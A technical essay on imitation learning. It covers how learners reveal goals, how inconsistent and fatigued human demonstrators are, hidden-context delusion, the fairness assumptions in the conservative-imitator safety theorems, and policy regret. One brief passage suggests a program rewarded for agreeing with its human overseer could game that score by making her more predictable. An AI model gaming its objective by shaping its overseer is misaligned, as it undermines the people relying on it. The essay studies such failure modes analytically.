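In the simplest example, a person chooses between two buttons. The first usually gives an apple and the second usually gives a banana, but with probability ε the result is the other fruit. The system tries to infer which fruit she prefers. If ε is one half, the buttons are equivalent, and a person who knows this chooses at random and reveals nothing. A person who is still learning reveals something about her preference on the second try. After getting an apple, she tends to press the same button again if she prefers apples and the other button if she prefers bananas. How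 much she reveals doesn't depend on ε. When ε is small, a person who already knows how the buttons work reveals more than one who is still learning.

Giles and Chan then built a task with four possible sets of goals that all lead a stationary demonstrator to behave identically, so watching her could never show which set was hers. When the demonstrator was instead a learner whose choices were not too random, the system became almost certain of the right goals within 500 demonstrations. In a small grid world with 25 possible sets of goals, the learner revealed more about the goals than the stationary demonstrator did when both chose quite randomly, but less when both chose more consistently.

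These advantages depend on modelling the person as a learner. In the grid world, the system initially gave the true goals a 4% probability. When it wrongly treated a learner as stationary, that probability was barely higher after 181 demonstrations. Treating a stationary demonstrator as a learner was about as bad. Smaller errors did less harm. For one type of learner, the system still gave the true goals a probability of at least 20% under a wide range of wrong assumptions about how she learned. Wrongly assuming a stationary demonstrator hurt most in the earliest demonstrations, which supports the common practice of letting people practise before recording them.

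All of these demonstrators were simulated, and Giles and Chan leave open whether real people learn as their models do. A system that has inferred the clerk's goals must still decide how to pursue them. If it plans for itself, it may act very differently from her, and neither the imitation bounds nor Cohen and Hutter's argument applies to its actions.

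## What is copied when a tired or inconsistent person's choices are pooled?

People's choices also vary for reasons other than learning. The clerk is tired some afternoons and cheerful some mornings, and she may decide the same application differently on Monday and on Thursday. Her files include all these decisions, so a town that fits one policy to them copies some kind of average of her behavior.

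### How often people repeat their own judgments

The most direct way to measure this variation is to show someone the same case twice without telling them. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, had 118 US pathologists diagnose a set of skin biopsies, then diagnose the same slides in a new order at least eight months later. The researchers grouped the diagnoses into five classes, from harmless moles to more advanced melanomas, each with its own suggested treatment. A pathologist's two diagnoses of a slide fell into the same class 66.9% of the time. The rate was 82.6% for the most serious class but 35.2% for class II, which covers moderately abnormal moles.

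The study deliberately included many hard cases. Class I makes up about 83% of diagnoses in ordinary practice but only 10% of the biopsies in the study. Weighting the five rates by how common each class is in practice gives about 72%, and the real figure is probably higher because class I cases in practice are more often clear-cut than those in the study.

The people who label data for language models may be no more consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked a chatbot, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. The rate was 73.9% when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. With so few people, the overall figure could easily be ten points too high or too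 low, but because of this inconsistency the researchers tested their models only on strong preferences.

People agree with their own earlier choices much more often when the criteria are clear and the gap is short. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) reports on courses that taught pathologists to estimate the share of tumour cells carrying a protein that guides the choice of drug. On the second day, the participants rescored 15 of the first day's cases under new labels. In 4,441 repeats, they agreed with themselves 95.9% of the time on whether the share reached 1%, and 91.4% of the time on whether it reached 50%. These rates are probably close to the best one can expect, because the participants had just learned a single scoring method and some may have remembered cases from the day before.

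Even a small inconsistency can change how a case near a threshold is classified. In *Inter- and intra-rater variability of MRI-based lesion size measurements in active surveillance* (2026), radiologists who measured prostate lesions twice agreed with themselves more closely than with each other, yet some lesions counted as clinically significant in only one of the two sessions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks for similar inconsistency in two widely used datasets of human ratings by counting pairs of nearly identical items that the same annotator scored at least 15 points apart. It concludes that a nontrivial share of the ratings may not reflect stable preferences.

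A low repeat rate doesn't prove that the person changed. Suppose someone has a favourite in each pair of answers and picks it 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. She then makes the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which is the rate in the chatbot study. Her policy is random but fixed, so the cloning bound covers it. People whose tastes had shifted in three days could produce the same 68%.

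The pattern of reversals can help distinguish noise, drift and mood. Drift in a common direction would make most reversals go the same way, but the pathologists in Bänfer and colleagues' study moved from below to above the 50% threshold 171 times and from above to below it 207 times. That looks mostly like noise, although individuals may have drifted in opposite directions. Mood would make reversals cluster on particular days, but two sessions per person are too few to show such clustering.

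*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes checking on annotators by repeating items, and basing their contracts on how often they agree with themselves. This assumes that committed annotators rarely contradict themselves. If committed annotators typically agree with themselves 68% of the time, such a contract would partly penalise them for having had to choose between closely matched options.

Demonstrations of physical skills also vary, but the figures here measure differences between people. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, asked 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, to teach a program to drive in a racing game. Average speed, the study's measure of performance, had a mean of 49.3 and a standard deviation of 13.6, even though everyone had practised beforehand. The paper also cites earlier findings that an unfamiliar remote control can make a layperson four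 to seven times slower at a daily task, and that giving many demonstrations is tiring. A dataset from many demonstrators therefore contains both the differences between them and the variation in each person's own performance.

### Time on task

Tiredness is one likely reason a demonstrator's choices change. During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch, and many laboratory studies have since found similar declines. Far fewer researchers have looked for the effect in real work.

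Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed data from 360 experts who examined the mammograms of about 1.07 million women in England. As the experts worked through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, their rate of detecting cancer did not change, but they recalled fewer women for further tests. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th. The average time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55. Accuracy rose overall because the experts recalled fewer healthy women.

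In half of the trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. Differences between the women are therefore unlikely to explain the decline.

An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find a small loss, with detected cancers falling by about 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers in both countries may have become more reluctant to recall anyone, with different consequences because the two programmes started from different thresholds. If so, tiredness affects whether readers act on their suspicions more than it affects what they can see.

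The change in behaviour matters for imitation whether or not accuracy falls. A reader's policy depends on how long she has been working, and a short break only partly resets it, so a program can reproduce the pattern only if its data include the times of her breaks. A program given only the images will recall women at one blended rate all day. This does little harm, since that rate is close to a reader's own rate somewhere in the middle of a session. Blending causes more trouble when several decisions have to fit together.

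### Five obstacles

Suppose a person drives a cart past five obstacles every day. On half the days she passes them all on the left, and on the other half she passes them all on the right. Nothing in the record shows in advance which side she will choose that day.

A clone that sees only the current obstacle learns that she goes left half the time, so it picks a side at random at each obstacle. The probability that it picks the same side all five times is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16. In the other 15/16 of runs, on average, it switches sides at least once, which she never did.

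The clone's choices have exactly the right frequencies at each obstacle, so checking it one obstacle at a time would reveal nothing wrong. Over whole runs, however, its squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is 1.5, out of a maximum of 2. More data cannot reduce this distance, because no policy that looks only at the current obstacle can reproduce her runs. A clone that outputs a steering angle and minimises squared error does even worse, because its best prediction is the average of left and right, which steers the cart straight into the first obstacle.

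A clone can match her pooled record much more closely if its input includes the run so far. It picks a side at random for the first obstacle and then keeps to it, as she did in each run. As the amount of data grows, its distance from her pooled record goes to zero.

When a demonstrator's habits change from day to day, the cloning bound applies to the mixture of those habits, here a left-hand driver and a right-hand driver. A perfect imitator of the mixture is still at a squared distance of 0.59 from each driver, because half of its runs are on the wrong side for that day. So the bound guarantees that the program will have left days and right days as often as the demonstrator did, but not that it will do what she would do today.

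Pooling can mean mixing the demonstrator's whole days, which yields only runs that she could have produced. It can also mean mixing her decisions separately, and most of the resulting runs are ones she could not have produced on any day.

### Two moods

The same difficulty arises with the clerk. Suppose she is rested on half of her mornings and worn out on the others. She checks each application carefully with probability 0.9 when rested and 0.5 when worn out. Her condition lasts all day and doesn't appear in the files.

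Before the first file, the probability of a careful check is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70. If she checks that file carefully, she is more likely to be rested. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is rested rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.643. The probability of a careful check on the next file becomes

$$0.643\times 0.9+0.357\times 0.5\;\approx\;0.757.$$

Now suppose that the program handles the first file and checks it carefully. That is no evidence about how she slept, so the probability that she would check the next file carefully is still 0.70. A program that treats its own act like one of hers will predict 0.757. After ten careful checks of its own, it will predict 0.90, although the correct probability is still 0.70. If its first check had been careless, it would have predicted 0.57. Its predictions are correct on average, but each one wrongly uses the program's own acts as evidence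 about her.

The right prediction therefore depends on who handled the earlier files, even though the clerk isn't reacting to the program. A hidden mood is enough to violate fairness, the condition that neither the demonstrator nor the environment depends on the query record.

With the obstacles, the clone with a memory also treats its own first move as evidence of what kind of day it is, but here that inference is why it succeeds. The driver's habit for the day affected only her own choices, so once she is absent, there is no fact about the day left for the clone to get wrong.

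If the clerk's moods also affect only her own decisions, a program that works alone should copy them in the same way. On a day with twenty files, she makes about 18 careful checks when rested and about 10 when worn out. A program that ignores its own acts makes about 14 every day, which is her average. Its total is between 13 and 15 on 53% of days, but hers is in that range on only 8%.

### Self-delusion

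Treating one's own acts as evidence is dangerous when the hidden fact also affects what happens next, as with the forged payslips. *Shaking the foundations* illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on her records correctly learns that a prize follows every choice she makes. If the model must choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

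In a longer test, the imitator chooses among five levers for twenty rounds. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. In three runs shown by Ortega and colleagues, an imitator that counted its own pulls as evidence found the best lever once and spent most of the other two runs on a wrong lever. An imitator that learned only from the payouts ended up pulling mostly the best lever in all three runs.

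The strength of the delusion can be calculated from the numbers in this test, although the paper doesn't do so. An expert is six times as likely to pull a lever when it is the best one as when it is not (0.6 against 0.1). A pull of the best lever is a third as likely to fail to pay out as a pull of another lever (0.25 against 0.75). If an imitator mistakes its own pulls for the expert's, each failed pull therefore doubles its odds that the lever it just tried is the best one, since 6 × 1/3 = 2.

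The remedy, much as in the conservative imitator, is to treat one's own actions as *interventions*, which can have effects but carry no information about their hidden causes. For networks, Ortega and colleagues propose a training method much like DAgger, in which the network acts and the expert, who knows the hidden fact, then shows what she would have done.

The method fails if only recordings of the expert are available. Once the network chooses differently from the recording, nobody knows what would have happened next or what the expert would have done. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem in 2021 and argued that any solution needs assumptions about the hidden fact. They also note that the delusion hardly matters when the observations soon reveal the hidden fact.

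### Unobserved contexts

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, worked out when an imitator can catch up with an expert who knows more than it does. The expert sees a context c, such as which lever is best, which stays fixed for the whole episode. The imitator sees only the history, and has to judge which context is likely. A method that learns only from recordings implicitly uses

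$$p_{\text{off}}(c\mid h_t)\;\propto\;p(c)\prod_{i<t}\pi_E(a_i\mid c,s_i)\,P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,c),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $a_i$ and $s_i$ are the action and state at step i, and the last factor is the probability of the next state. An on-policy method leaves out the factor $\pi_E(a_i\mid c,s_i)$. The rest of the formula is the same.

In a version of the lever game, the expert chose correctly 80% of the time and the feedback was wrong 30% of the time. The off-policy imitator picked a lever at random and was still pulling it after 2,000 steps, so it was right in about one run in five. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*. The on-policy imitator eventually matched the expert. Across other noise levels, the on-policy method worked whenever the feedback carried any information, while a slight change could make the off-policy method fail where it had succeeded. The off-policy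 method did better when the expert was less reliable, which makes each of the imitator's own pulls count for less in the formula.

Their main theorem bounds the *average imitation gap*, which is the expert's average reward per step minus the imitator's. As the episode gets longer, the limit of the gap satisfies

$$\text{on-policy: } \text{gap}\le H\,\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty),\qquad\qquad \text{off-policy: } \text{gap}\le \Sigma_{\text{off}}(\infty).$$

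Here $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ is the imitator's long-run error in matching the expert on histories the imitator itself generates, and H is the largest loss one mistake can cause before the expert would have recovered from it. $\Sigma_{\text{off}}(\infty)$ adds up errors from the entire episode, including those made before the imitator can know the context. If the history eventually reveals the context, mistakes are recoverable and the imitator's policy class is rich enough, the on-policy gap goes to zero. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the off-policy bound is tight for some problems, even though the error at each step vanishes in the long run.

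They then tested simulated running robots. The expert knew the target speed, but in one task the learner could see only whether it was above or below that speed. Giving a behaviour cloner the last five steps of history made it perform worse, as the latching argument predicts. DAgger showed no such sharp decline with the extra history, and with enough time it predicted the expert's actions better.

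These results assume that the context stays the same for the whole episode, so they don't cover a clerk whose mood changes at lunchtime. They also require the context to have observable effects, as a good lever does through its payouts. If the clerk's mood affects only her own decisions, the program can run for years without receiving any evidence of it.

In that case on-policy labels can do harm. None of these papers discusses this, but it follows from the obstacle example. Suppose the driver labels the program's runs and, at every obstacle, recommends her side for that day. Her side doesn't depend on the program's earlier moves, so after any history half of the labels are left and half are right. DAgger then learns to choose at random at each obstacle, and only 1 run in 16 stays on one side. Cloning her own complete runs, using a program that remembers its earlier moves, would have avoided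 this.

The better method depends on whether the hidden fact is about the world or only about the person's state of mind, and the town may not be able to tell which from its files.

### When the average is better than the person

If a person's inconsistency is mostly noise, the town may not want it copied. Suppose that each time the clerk reads a file, she has an independent 80% chance of reaching the decision she would endorse on reflection. The majority decision from three readings would be right 90% of the time, and from five readings 94%.

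Most of the evidence on pooling concerns different people judging the same case. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists classified 792 suspicious skin lesions. All eight agreed on only 53.5% of them, but at least five agreed on 90.9%. A majority label can still hide a lot of doubt. Only 10 of the 73 lesions that the panel finally labelled as non-invasive melanomas had unanimous support. Pooling also takes a lot of annotation. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares ratings of text and audio, finds that preference ratings need three or four raters per item for moderate reliability, and about nine times the annotation of a single rater for good reliability.

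Behaviour cloning copies the clerk's slips along with everything else, because it takes no such vote. To cancel the noise, the program has to take the most probable action every time. This can make it more consistent than she was, but the cloning bound no longer applies, because it covers a program that reproduces her probabilities. The same rule would also solve the problem with the cart. If the driver went left on 51% of days, a clone with no memory that followed the rule would pass all five obstacles on the left.

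Voting also needs independent errors, and a mood that affects several readings makes their errors correlated. In the two-mood example, a single reading is careful with probability 0.70. The majority of three readings on three different days is careful with probability 0.78, and this approaches 1 as more days are added. Three readings on the same day give only 0.74, and more readings that day never raise the probability above 0.75.

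## Which bounds fail when the demonstrator responds to the imitator?

A hidden mood can make the clerk's next decision depend on who handled the earlier files, and so can many ordinary effects of working beside a program. Cohen and colleagues allow for all these effects in their three theorems about how rarely the imitator asks the clerk, how likely it is to keep the true model in its top set, and how closely it matches the clerk at each step. Two further theorems exclude any dependence on who acted. They compare events in a town that uses the imitator with what would have happened if the clerk had done all the work.

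### Fairness and the two theorems that need it

The extra condition is *fairness*, which is defined using the query record, the part of the history that shows who chose each action. By Definition 11, the clerk is fair if her action probabilities depend on past actions and observations but not on the query record. The environment, which includes the applicants, is fair if the next observation doesn't depend on the query record, including its entry for the current step. Cohen and colleagues argue that if the world responds differently to the same action depending on who chose it, it is unclear what imitation would accomplish.

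Theorem 4 concerns the first t steps of actions and observations, ignoring who chose what. It compares their distribution when the imitator is at work, asking the clerk when it is unsure, with their distribution when she makes every decision. If the clerk and the environment are fair and α is below the prior weight $w(\pi^d)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}_t \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal A|^{1/3}\left(24/w(\pi^d)+12\right)^{1/3}}{\alpha\left(1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)\right)^2}\;t^{2/3}\;-\;\log\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{w(\pi^d)}\right).$$

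$\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over the records that the imitator produces, where $p$ is a record's probability with the imitator and $q$ is its probability with the clerk alone. Both distributions are conditional on the true policy staying in the top set.

The total divergence may grow forever, but no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step tends to zero. With a long enough record, an auditor might tell that the clerk hadn't worked alone, but the average evidence per file would keep shrinking. Because the divergence is asymmetric, it is large if the imitator does things the clerk would almost never do, but can stay small if the imitator never does some of the things she does.

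Theorem 5 is about a single event, such as the fund paying a gang of fraudsters at some point in the first year. Let b be the event's probability when the clerk does all the work. Let p be the probability that the event happens with the imitator at work and the true policy in the top set throughout. The published bound is a rearrangement of an inequality from its proof,

$$p\;\le\; b\,\exp\left[\left(\frac{t^2 s}{p}\right)^{1/3}\right],$$

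where s is the right-hand side of Theorem 1. As b tends to zero, p does too. The theorem needs no limit on how bad the event can be, unlike the earlier guarantees that Cohen and colleagues review, which assume a bounded loss.

Like the other theorems, Theorem 5 gives a weak bound. With the values used earlier (three actions, a prior weight of 1/1,000 and an α of 1/100,000), s is about 7 × 10¹⁹. To keep p below 1% over a year of 5,000 files, b would have to be below about 10 to the power of −2.4 billion. A cruder argument gives a better bound. The proof multiplies the event's probability by at most 1 + θ at each step, where θ is the query probability. Since θ is never above 1, p is at most 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ × b, and b only has to be below about 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁷. Theorem 5 improves on this bound only after about 2 × 10²² files.

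It is most useful for an event that the clerk would never cause. Then b is zero, so p is also zero from the first file onwards, for any value of s.

### Where the proof uses fairness

Consider one step at which the true policy is in the top set. The imitator takes action a by itself with a probability no higher than the clerk's. It also asks her with probability θ, and she then takes action a with her own probability. Adding the two gives

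$$\pi^i(a\mid h_{<t})\;\le\;(1+\theta_t)\,\pi^d(a\mid h_{<t}),$$

where $\pi^i$ now covers both ways in which the action can come about.

In the earlier example with three models, the imitator approved by itself with probability 0.5, refused with 0.1, asked for papers with 0.1 and queried the clerk with 0.3. If the clerk's true probabilities for the three actions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the totals including her answers are 0.68, 0.19 and 0.13. Asking for papers is now 1.3 times as likely as with the clerk alone, and this factor, 1 + θ, is the largest possible for any action.

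Over t steps, the factors multiply. For any record of actions and observations,

$$\frac{P(\text{record with the imitator at work})}{P(\text{record with the clerk alone})}\;\le\;\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}(1+\theta_k).$$

The proof requires fairness here. The inequality for a single step uses the clerk's probabilities after a history in which the program made some of the decisions, but the denominator requires her probabilities after the same decisions if she had made them all herself. A fair clerk has the same probabilities in both cases, so they cancel. The applicants' responses cancel only if the environment is fair too. Theorem 4 depends on the same cancellation, because its proof splits the logarithm of this fraction into one term for each step.

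The paper doesn't work out what happens when the clerk is unfair, but the proof shows where the damage occurs. Each step gains an extra factor,

$$r_k=\frac{\pi^d(a_k\mid\text{the actual history})}{\pi^d(a_k\mid\text{the same history with every decision hers})}.$$

Rare querying makes θ small but does not bring r closer to 1. It may even move r further from 1, because the program then acts more often.

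### Sorting human responses

Definition 11 suggests a simple test. The clerk is unfair if changing who made some of the decisions in a history, but not the decisions or their results, would change the probabilities of her next choice. The table sorts everyday cases by this test, but the sorting does not come from the paper.

| What the clerk's next decision depends on | Fair? |
|---|---|
| How many approved applicants turned out to have concealed income, whoever approved them | Yes |
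| The date, or how much money is left | Yes |
| Whether the program made the last ten decisions | No |
| How many files she has handled since her last break | No |
| How recently she last dealt with a forged document herself | No |
| A mood that the files don't record | No |

A fair clerk can therefore react strongly to the program. If it approves too many applicants in the morning and the money runs low, she can be strict in the afternoon, as long as she would have been equally strict after approving them herself. She is unfair if she is strict because she distrusts the program.

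Fatigue and practice violate fairness even if the clerk has never heard of the program. A clerk who has handled three of the day's twenty files is fresher at five o'clock than one who has handled all twenty, although the two days may look identical apart from who made each decision. If she works better when fresh, the imitator learns from a better clerk than the one who used to work alone. When fairness fails, the two theorems no longer limit how much the results can differ, but the results don't necessarily get worse. Lost practice is more worrying, because she may handle a forged document badly when the program finally asks her about one.

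Cohen and colleagues describe fairness informally as the clerk and the environment having no access to "the imitator's internals". The definition itself is stricter, because a tired clerk can violate it without such access.

As the two-mood example showed, a demonstrator with a hidden mood fails the test even if nobody reacts to anything. The town can fix this by recording her mood each morning, because her choices then depend on the recorded history and no longer on who made the earlier decisions.

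Recording her fatigue wouldn't have the same effect. Her choices would then depend on the recorded level, which would make her fair. But that level would depend on how many files she had handled, so the environment would become unfair. Recording a condition restores fairness only if sharing the work doesn't affect that condition.

The environment can also be unfair in more obvious ways. Applicants may appeal a refusal more often if they know that a program made it, or a court may treat a program's refusals differently from a person's.

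### A clerk who checks half the payments

Suppose the clerk decides, before each payment goes out, whether to check the applicant's bank details. When she does all the work, she checks 99% of payments. Once the program has handled 100 payments, she relaxes and checks 50% of those that reach her. Her policy is a fixed function of the history, so it can be on the imitator's list.

Suppose the top set contains her true model and an equally weighted rival in which she never relaxes. As in the earlier example with ten bad cases, the imitator starts asking her when the two models first disagree. Here it asks with probability 0.49. With α at 1/100,000, about eight of her answers remove the rival from the top set, and the imitator gets them within about 17 payments. After that, it stops asking and checks half of all payments.

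The first three theorems hold throughout. The imitator detected the change, queried the clerk at the right time and learned to decide as she does now. If the town audited it against her current decisions, its decisions would match.

The guarantee comparing the imitator with the careful clerk fails. The probability that at least ten of a day's twenty payments go out unchecked is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with the careful clerk and 59% with the imitator. If she were fair, a day without queries could not have raised this probability, because every factor 1 + θ would be 1. Here each skipped check adds a factor r of 0.50/0.01, or 50. Over a year of 5,000 payments, the expected number of unchecked payments rises from 50 to 2,500.

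A mild reaction does much less damage. If the clerk had relaxed only from 99% to 98.9%, each skipped check would multiply the probability by 1.1, and a day with ten skipped checks would become about 2.6 times as likely. The town could keep an approximate version of the comparison if it had a limit on r. That limit would have to come from evidence about how people behave beside such programs, because the clerk's old files can't contain it.

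### Hiding who made the decisions

The town could try to make the clerk fair by removing the names from the files. She would see each decision and what happened next, but not whether she or the program made the decision. The program would keep the full query record, which it needs to learn.

This removes responses that depend on knowing who acted, such as trusting the program, resenting it or correcting for its supposed generosity. It doesn't remove them completely, because she remembers some of her own cases and can work out that someone else handled the rest. She will also probably guess why if only one file in twenty reaches her.

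Even if the disguise is perfect, practice and fatigue still affect her decisions, because they depend on the work she has done and not on what she believes. The town could have her decide every file and use her answer only when the imitator asks for it. Her practice and fatigue would then be the same as before, but the program would save her no work. Having her practise on old files instead would preserve some of her skill with less work.

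Hiding which decisions are the program's also makes it less safe to use. If the program keeps making the same mistake, such as approving everyone with a particular employer, a clerk who doesn't know which decisions it made is less likely to notice the pattern and watch for it.

### People who respond to what the program would do

People may respond to what the program would do in situations that haven't occurred, as well as to actual decisions. Suppose the clerk easily recognises invented landlords, so nobody submits one and her files contain no examples. A program can match every decision in those files and still pay the first invented landlord an applicant submits. Once applicants realise this, they will submit more of them.

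Definition 11 doesn't cover this case well. These applicants may not care who made any past decision, so their behaviour can pass its test. But they behave differently in the program's town than in the clerk's, because the program and the clerk follow different rules for invented landlords. Theorem 5 assumes the same environment for both towns, so it doesn't apply.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) studied this type of response in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*. In their setting, the demonstrator is a coordinator who recommends an action to each member of a group, and the learner imitates the coordinator. One of their examples is a navigation service that learns from the recommendations of its previous version. Drivers may follow its advice or take a route that suits them better.

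Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be the expected total reward of person i when everyone follows the advice of coordinator σ. Let $J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)$ be that person's reward when everyone else follows the advice but person i applies a deviation $\phi_i$, a rule that says what to do instead in each state. With $\sigma_E$ for the demonstrator and σ for the learner,

$$\text{value gap}=\max_i\big[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)\big],$$

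$$R(\sigma)=\max_{i,\,\phi_i}\big[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)\big],\qquad \text{regret gap}=R(\sigma)-R(\sigma_E).$$

The value gap measures how much worse off someone can be with the learner's advice if everybody obeys. The regret R is the most that any one person could gain by deviating alone. This differs from the static and dynamic regret of an online learner. If R is zero, nobody can gain by deviating alone, and the advice forms a *correlated equilibrium*.

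Tang and colleagues give an example in which the value gap is zero and the regret gap is nearly as large as it can be. Two people share all rewards over H steps. If both follow the demonstrator's first recommendation, they enter a series of states that pay nothing. If the first person deviates, they reach a state that never appears in the demonstrations. In that state, the demonstrator would recommend that the second person take an action that makes it worthless for the first to deviate again. The learner recommends a different action, so the first person can deviate again and earn both of them H − 2 points.

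The demonstrator's regret is zero and the learner's is H − 2, or 18 in an episode of 20 steps. Yet the learner reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly in every state that occurs when people obey. The deviation benefits both people in this game, but it shows that matching the records doesn't make the advice stable. We can't infer from the value gap what the demonstrator would have recommended after a deviation.

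*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) describes a game closer to the invented landlord. It has only three states, and one player's gain is the other's loss. The second player can move the game into a state where a competent first player comes out ahead. Against the expert this move would be a mistake, so it never appears in the data. A learner imitating the first player therefore doesn't know how to play in that state, and the second player profits by moving the game there.

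### What coverage or queries can do

Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms, which get the missing information in different ways. MALICE works from recorded demonstrations but needs *coverage*, meaning that the demonstrator visits every state with probability at least β, for some β > 0. MALICE gives more weight to recorded decisions in states that would become common if people deviated. BLADES needs a demonstrator who will answer questions, as in DAgger, but doesn't need coverage. In each round, it runs the learner's policy under every possible deviation by every person, asks the demonstrator for recommendations in the states that come up, and trains on all the answers so far.

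Both also assume that the demonstrator could recover from a single deviation while losing at most u in reward. If the error on the reweighted or queried states is ε, the regret gap is then at most of order εuH. Ordinary cloning of the joint behaviour has only a weaker bound of order εuH/β, even with coverage. With 1,000 states, β can't be above 0.001, so if ε is 0.01, u is 2 and H is 20, the first bound is 0.4 and the second is at least 400, ignoring constants. Regret can't exceed 40 in this example if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

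The town probably can't satisfy the coverage condition. The clerk's files would have to include invented landlords, but her skill at spotting them keeps them out. BLADES avoids this problem but is impractical as written, because with ten states and three actions, a single person has 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible deviations. Tang and colleagues leave practical approximations to future work.

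Freihaut and colleagues show that a learner needs either data covering the states a deviating player could reach or an expert who answers queries. They measure success by the *Nash gap*, which in their two-player games is the total that the players could gain by each switching to a best response. Without queries, any algorithm needs at least on the order of C/ε² samples to reduce this gap to ε. C measures how much more often a deviating player could reach a state than it appears in the data, including through deviations that would be foolish against the expert. If such a state never appears in the data, C is infinite, and there are games in which every learner keeps a gap of at least (H − 1)/60 even with unlimited data. If the expert answers queries, their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² answers and no coverage. The best earlier method needed on the order of 1/ε⁸, so for an ε of 0.1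 the ε-dependent factor falls from 100 million to 100.

In some games, people's incentives make the missing information unnecessary. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, confirm that exact matching can fail when the demonstrations leave out states. They then consider experts with *dominant strategies*, meaning that each person's policy is best whatever the others do. For such experts, the Nash gap is at most of order nε/(1 − γ)², where n is the number of people, ε is the cloning error and γ is the discount factor, which makes each later step count for less. With two people, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, this is 8 out of a possible 40, again ignoring constants.

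For the fund, this would hold if honesty were an applicant's best choice no matter who decided, perhaps because the tax office reported everyone's income directly. Applicants would then have no reason to change their behaviour in response to the program's weaknesses.

The conservative imitator has some protection of its own against a claim that names an invented landlord. Such a claim should make its top models disagree, which leads it to query the clerk. This works only if at least one of those models predicts that the clerk would refuse the claim, and if the clerk can still recognise the trick.

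### Regret when the other side reacts

Online learning theory has had to deal with the same difference between responding to the learner's actual past and responding to a different one. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the usual definition of regret loses much of its meaning when the other side adapts. Suppose the learner has taken actions $X_1,\dots,X_T$ and the loss $f_t$ in round t may depend on all the actions so far. The two ways of comparing the learner with someone who always chooses y are

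$$\text{ordinary: }\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T\big[f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\big],$$

$$\text{policy regret: }\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T\big[f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(y,\dots,y)\big].$$

Ordinary regret and policy regret both use the action y that makes the regret largest. Ordinary regret changes only today's action to y and keeps the other side's reactions to everything the learner did before. Arora and colleagues point out that this describes an impossible situation, in which the other side responds to the learner's real choices while the learner makes different ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also says that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the other side reacts to the learner. Policy regret compares the learner's result with what would have happened if the learner had chosen y from the beginning.

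Suppose the town chooses each morning whether the clerk or the program will handle the payments, and its loss is the share of payments that go out unchecked. It picks the program on the first day. The clerk then relaxes and permanently skips half her checks, and the program copies her, so every later day has a loss of 0.50 whichever of them does the work. Ordinary regret for those days is zero, because switching back to the clerk wouldn't reduce the loss. Policy regret is 0.49 a day, or about 122 over a year of 250 working days, because the clerk would have skipped only 1% of checks if she had always worked alone.

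Theorem 3, like ordinary regret, measures the conservative imitator's error against how the clerk behaves after the imitator's actual decisions. Theorem 5, like policy regret, compares the whole course of events with one in which the imitator never acted. Cohen and colleagues can connect the two theorems only by assuming fairness.

Arora and colleagues also describe how a learner could exploit the ordinary definition of regret. It can repeat an action that causes the other side to make every option equally bad. Its regret then stops growing, although it has learned nothing useful. Similarly, a program rewarded for agreeing with the clerk over the long run might raise its score by making her more predictable. The conservative imitator has no such objective, but it can still change her as a side effect.

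No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every possible reaction. In the proof, the other side reacts only to the learner's first action. If that action was wrong, the learner suffers the maximum loss in every later round. Policy regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even though ordinary regret is zero. The clerk who relaxes for good after the first day reacts in a similar but milder way.

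The prospects are better if reactions wear off. Suppose the loss depends only on the current action and the last m. Arora and colleagues take any algorithm with low ordinary regret and make it repeat each choice for a block of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m. The algorithm sees only the average loss over the block. If its ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

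$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The middle term covers the first m rounds of each block, when the other side is still reacting to the previous choice. For a standard learner choosing among a few options, the regret bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

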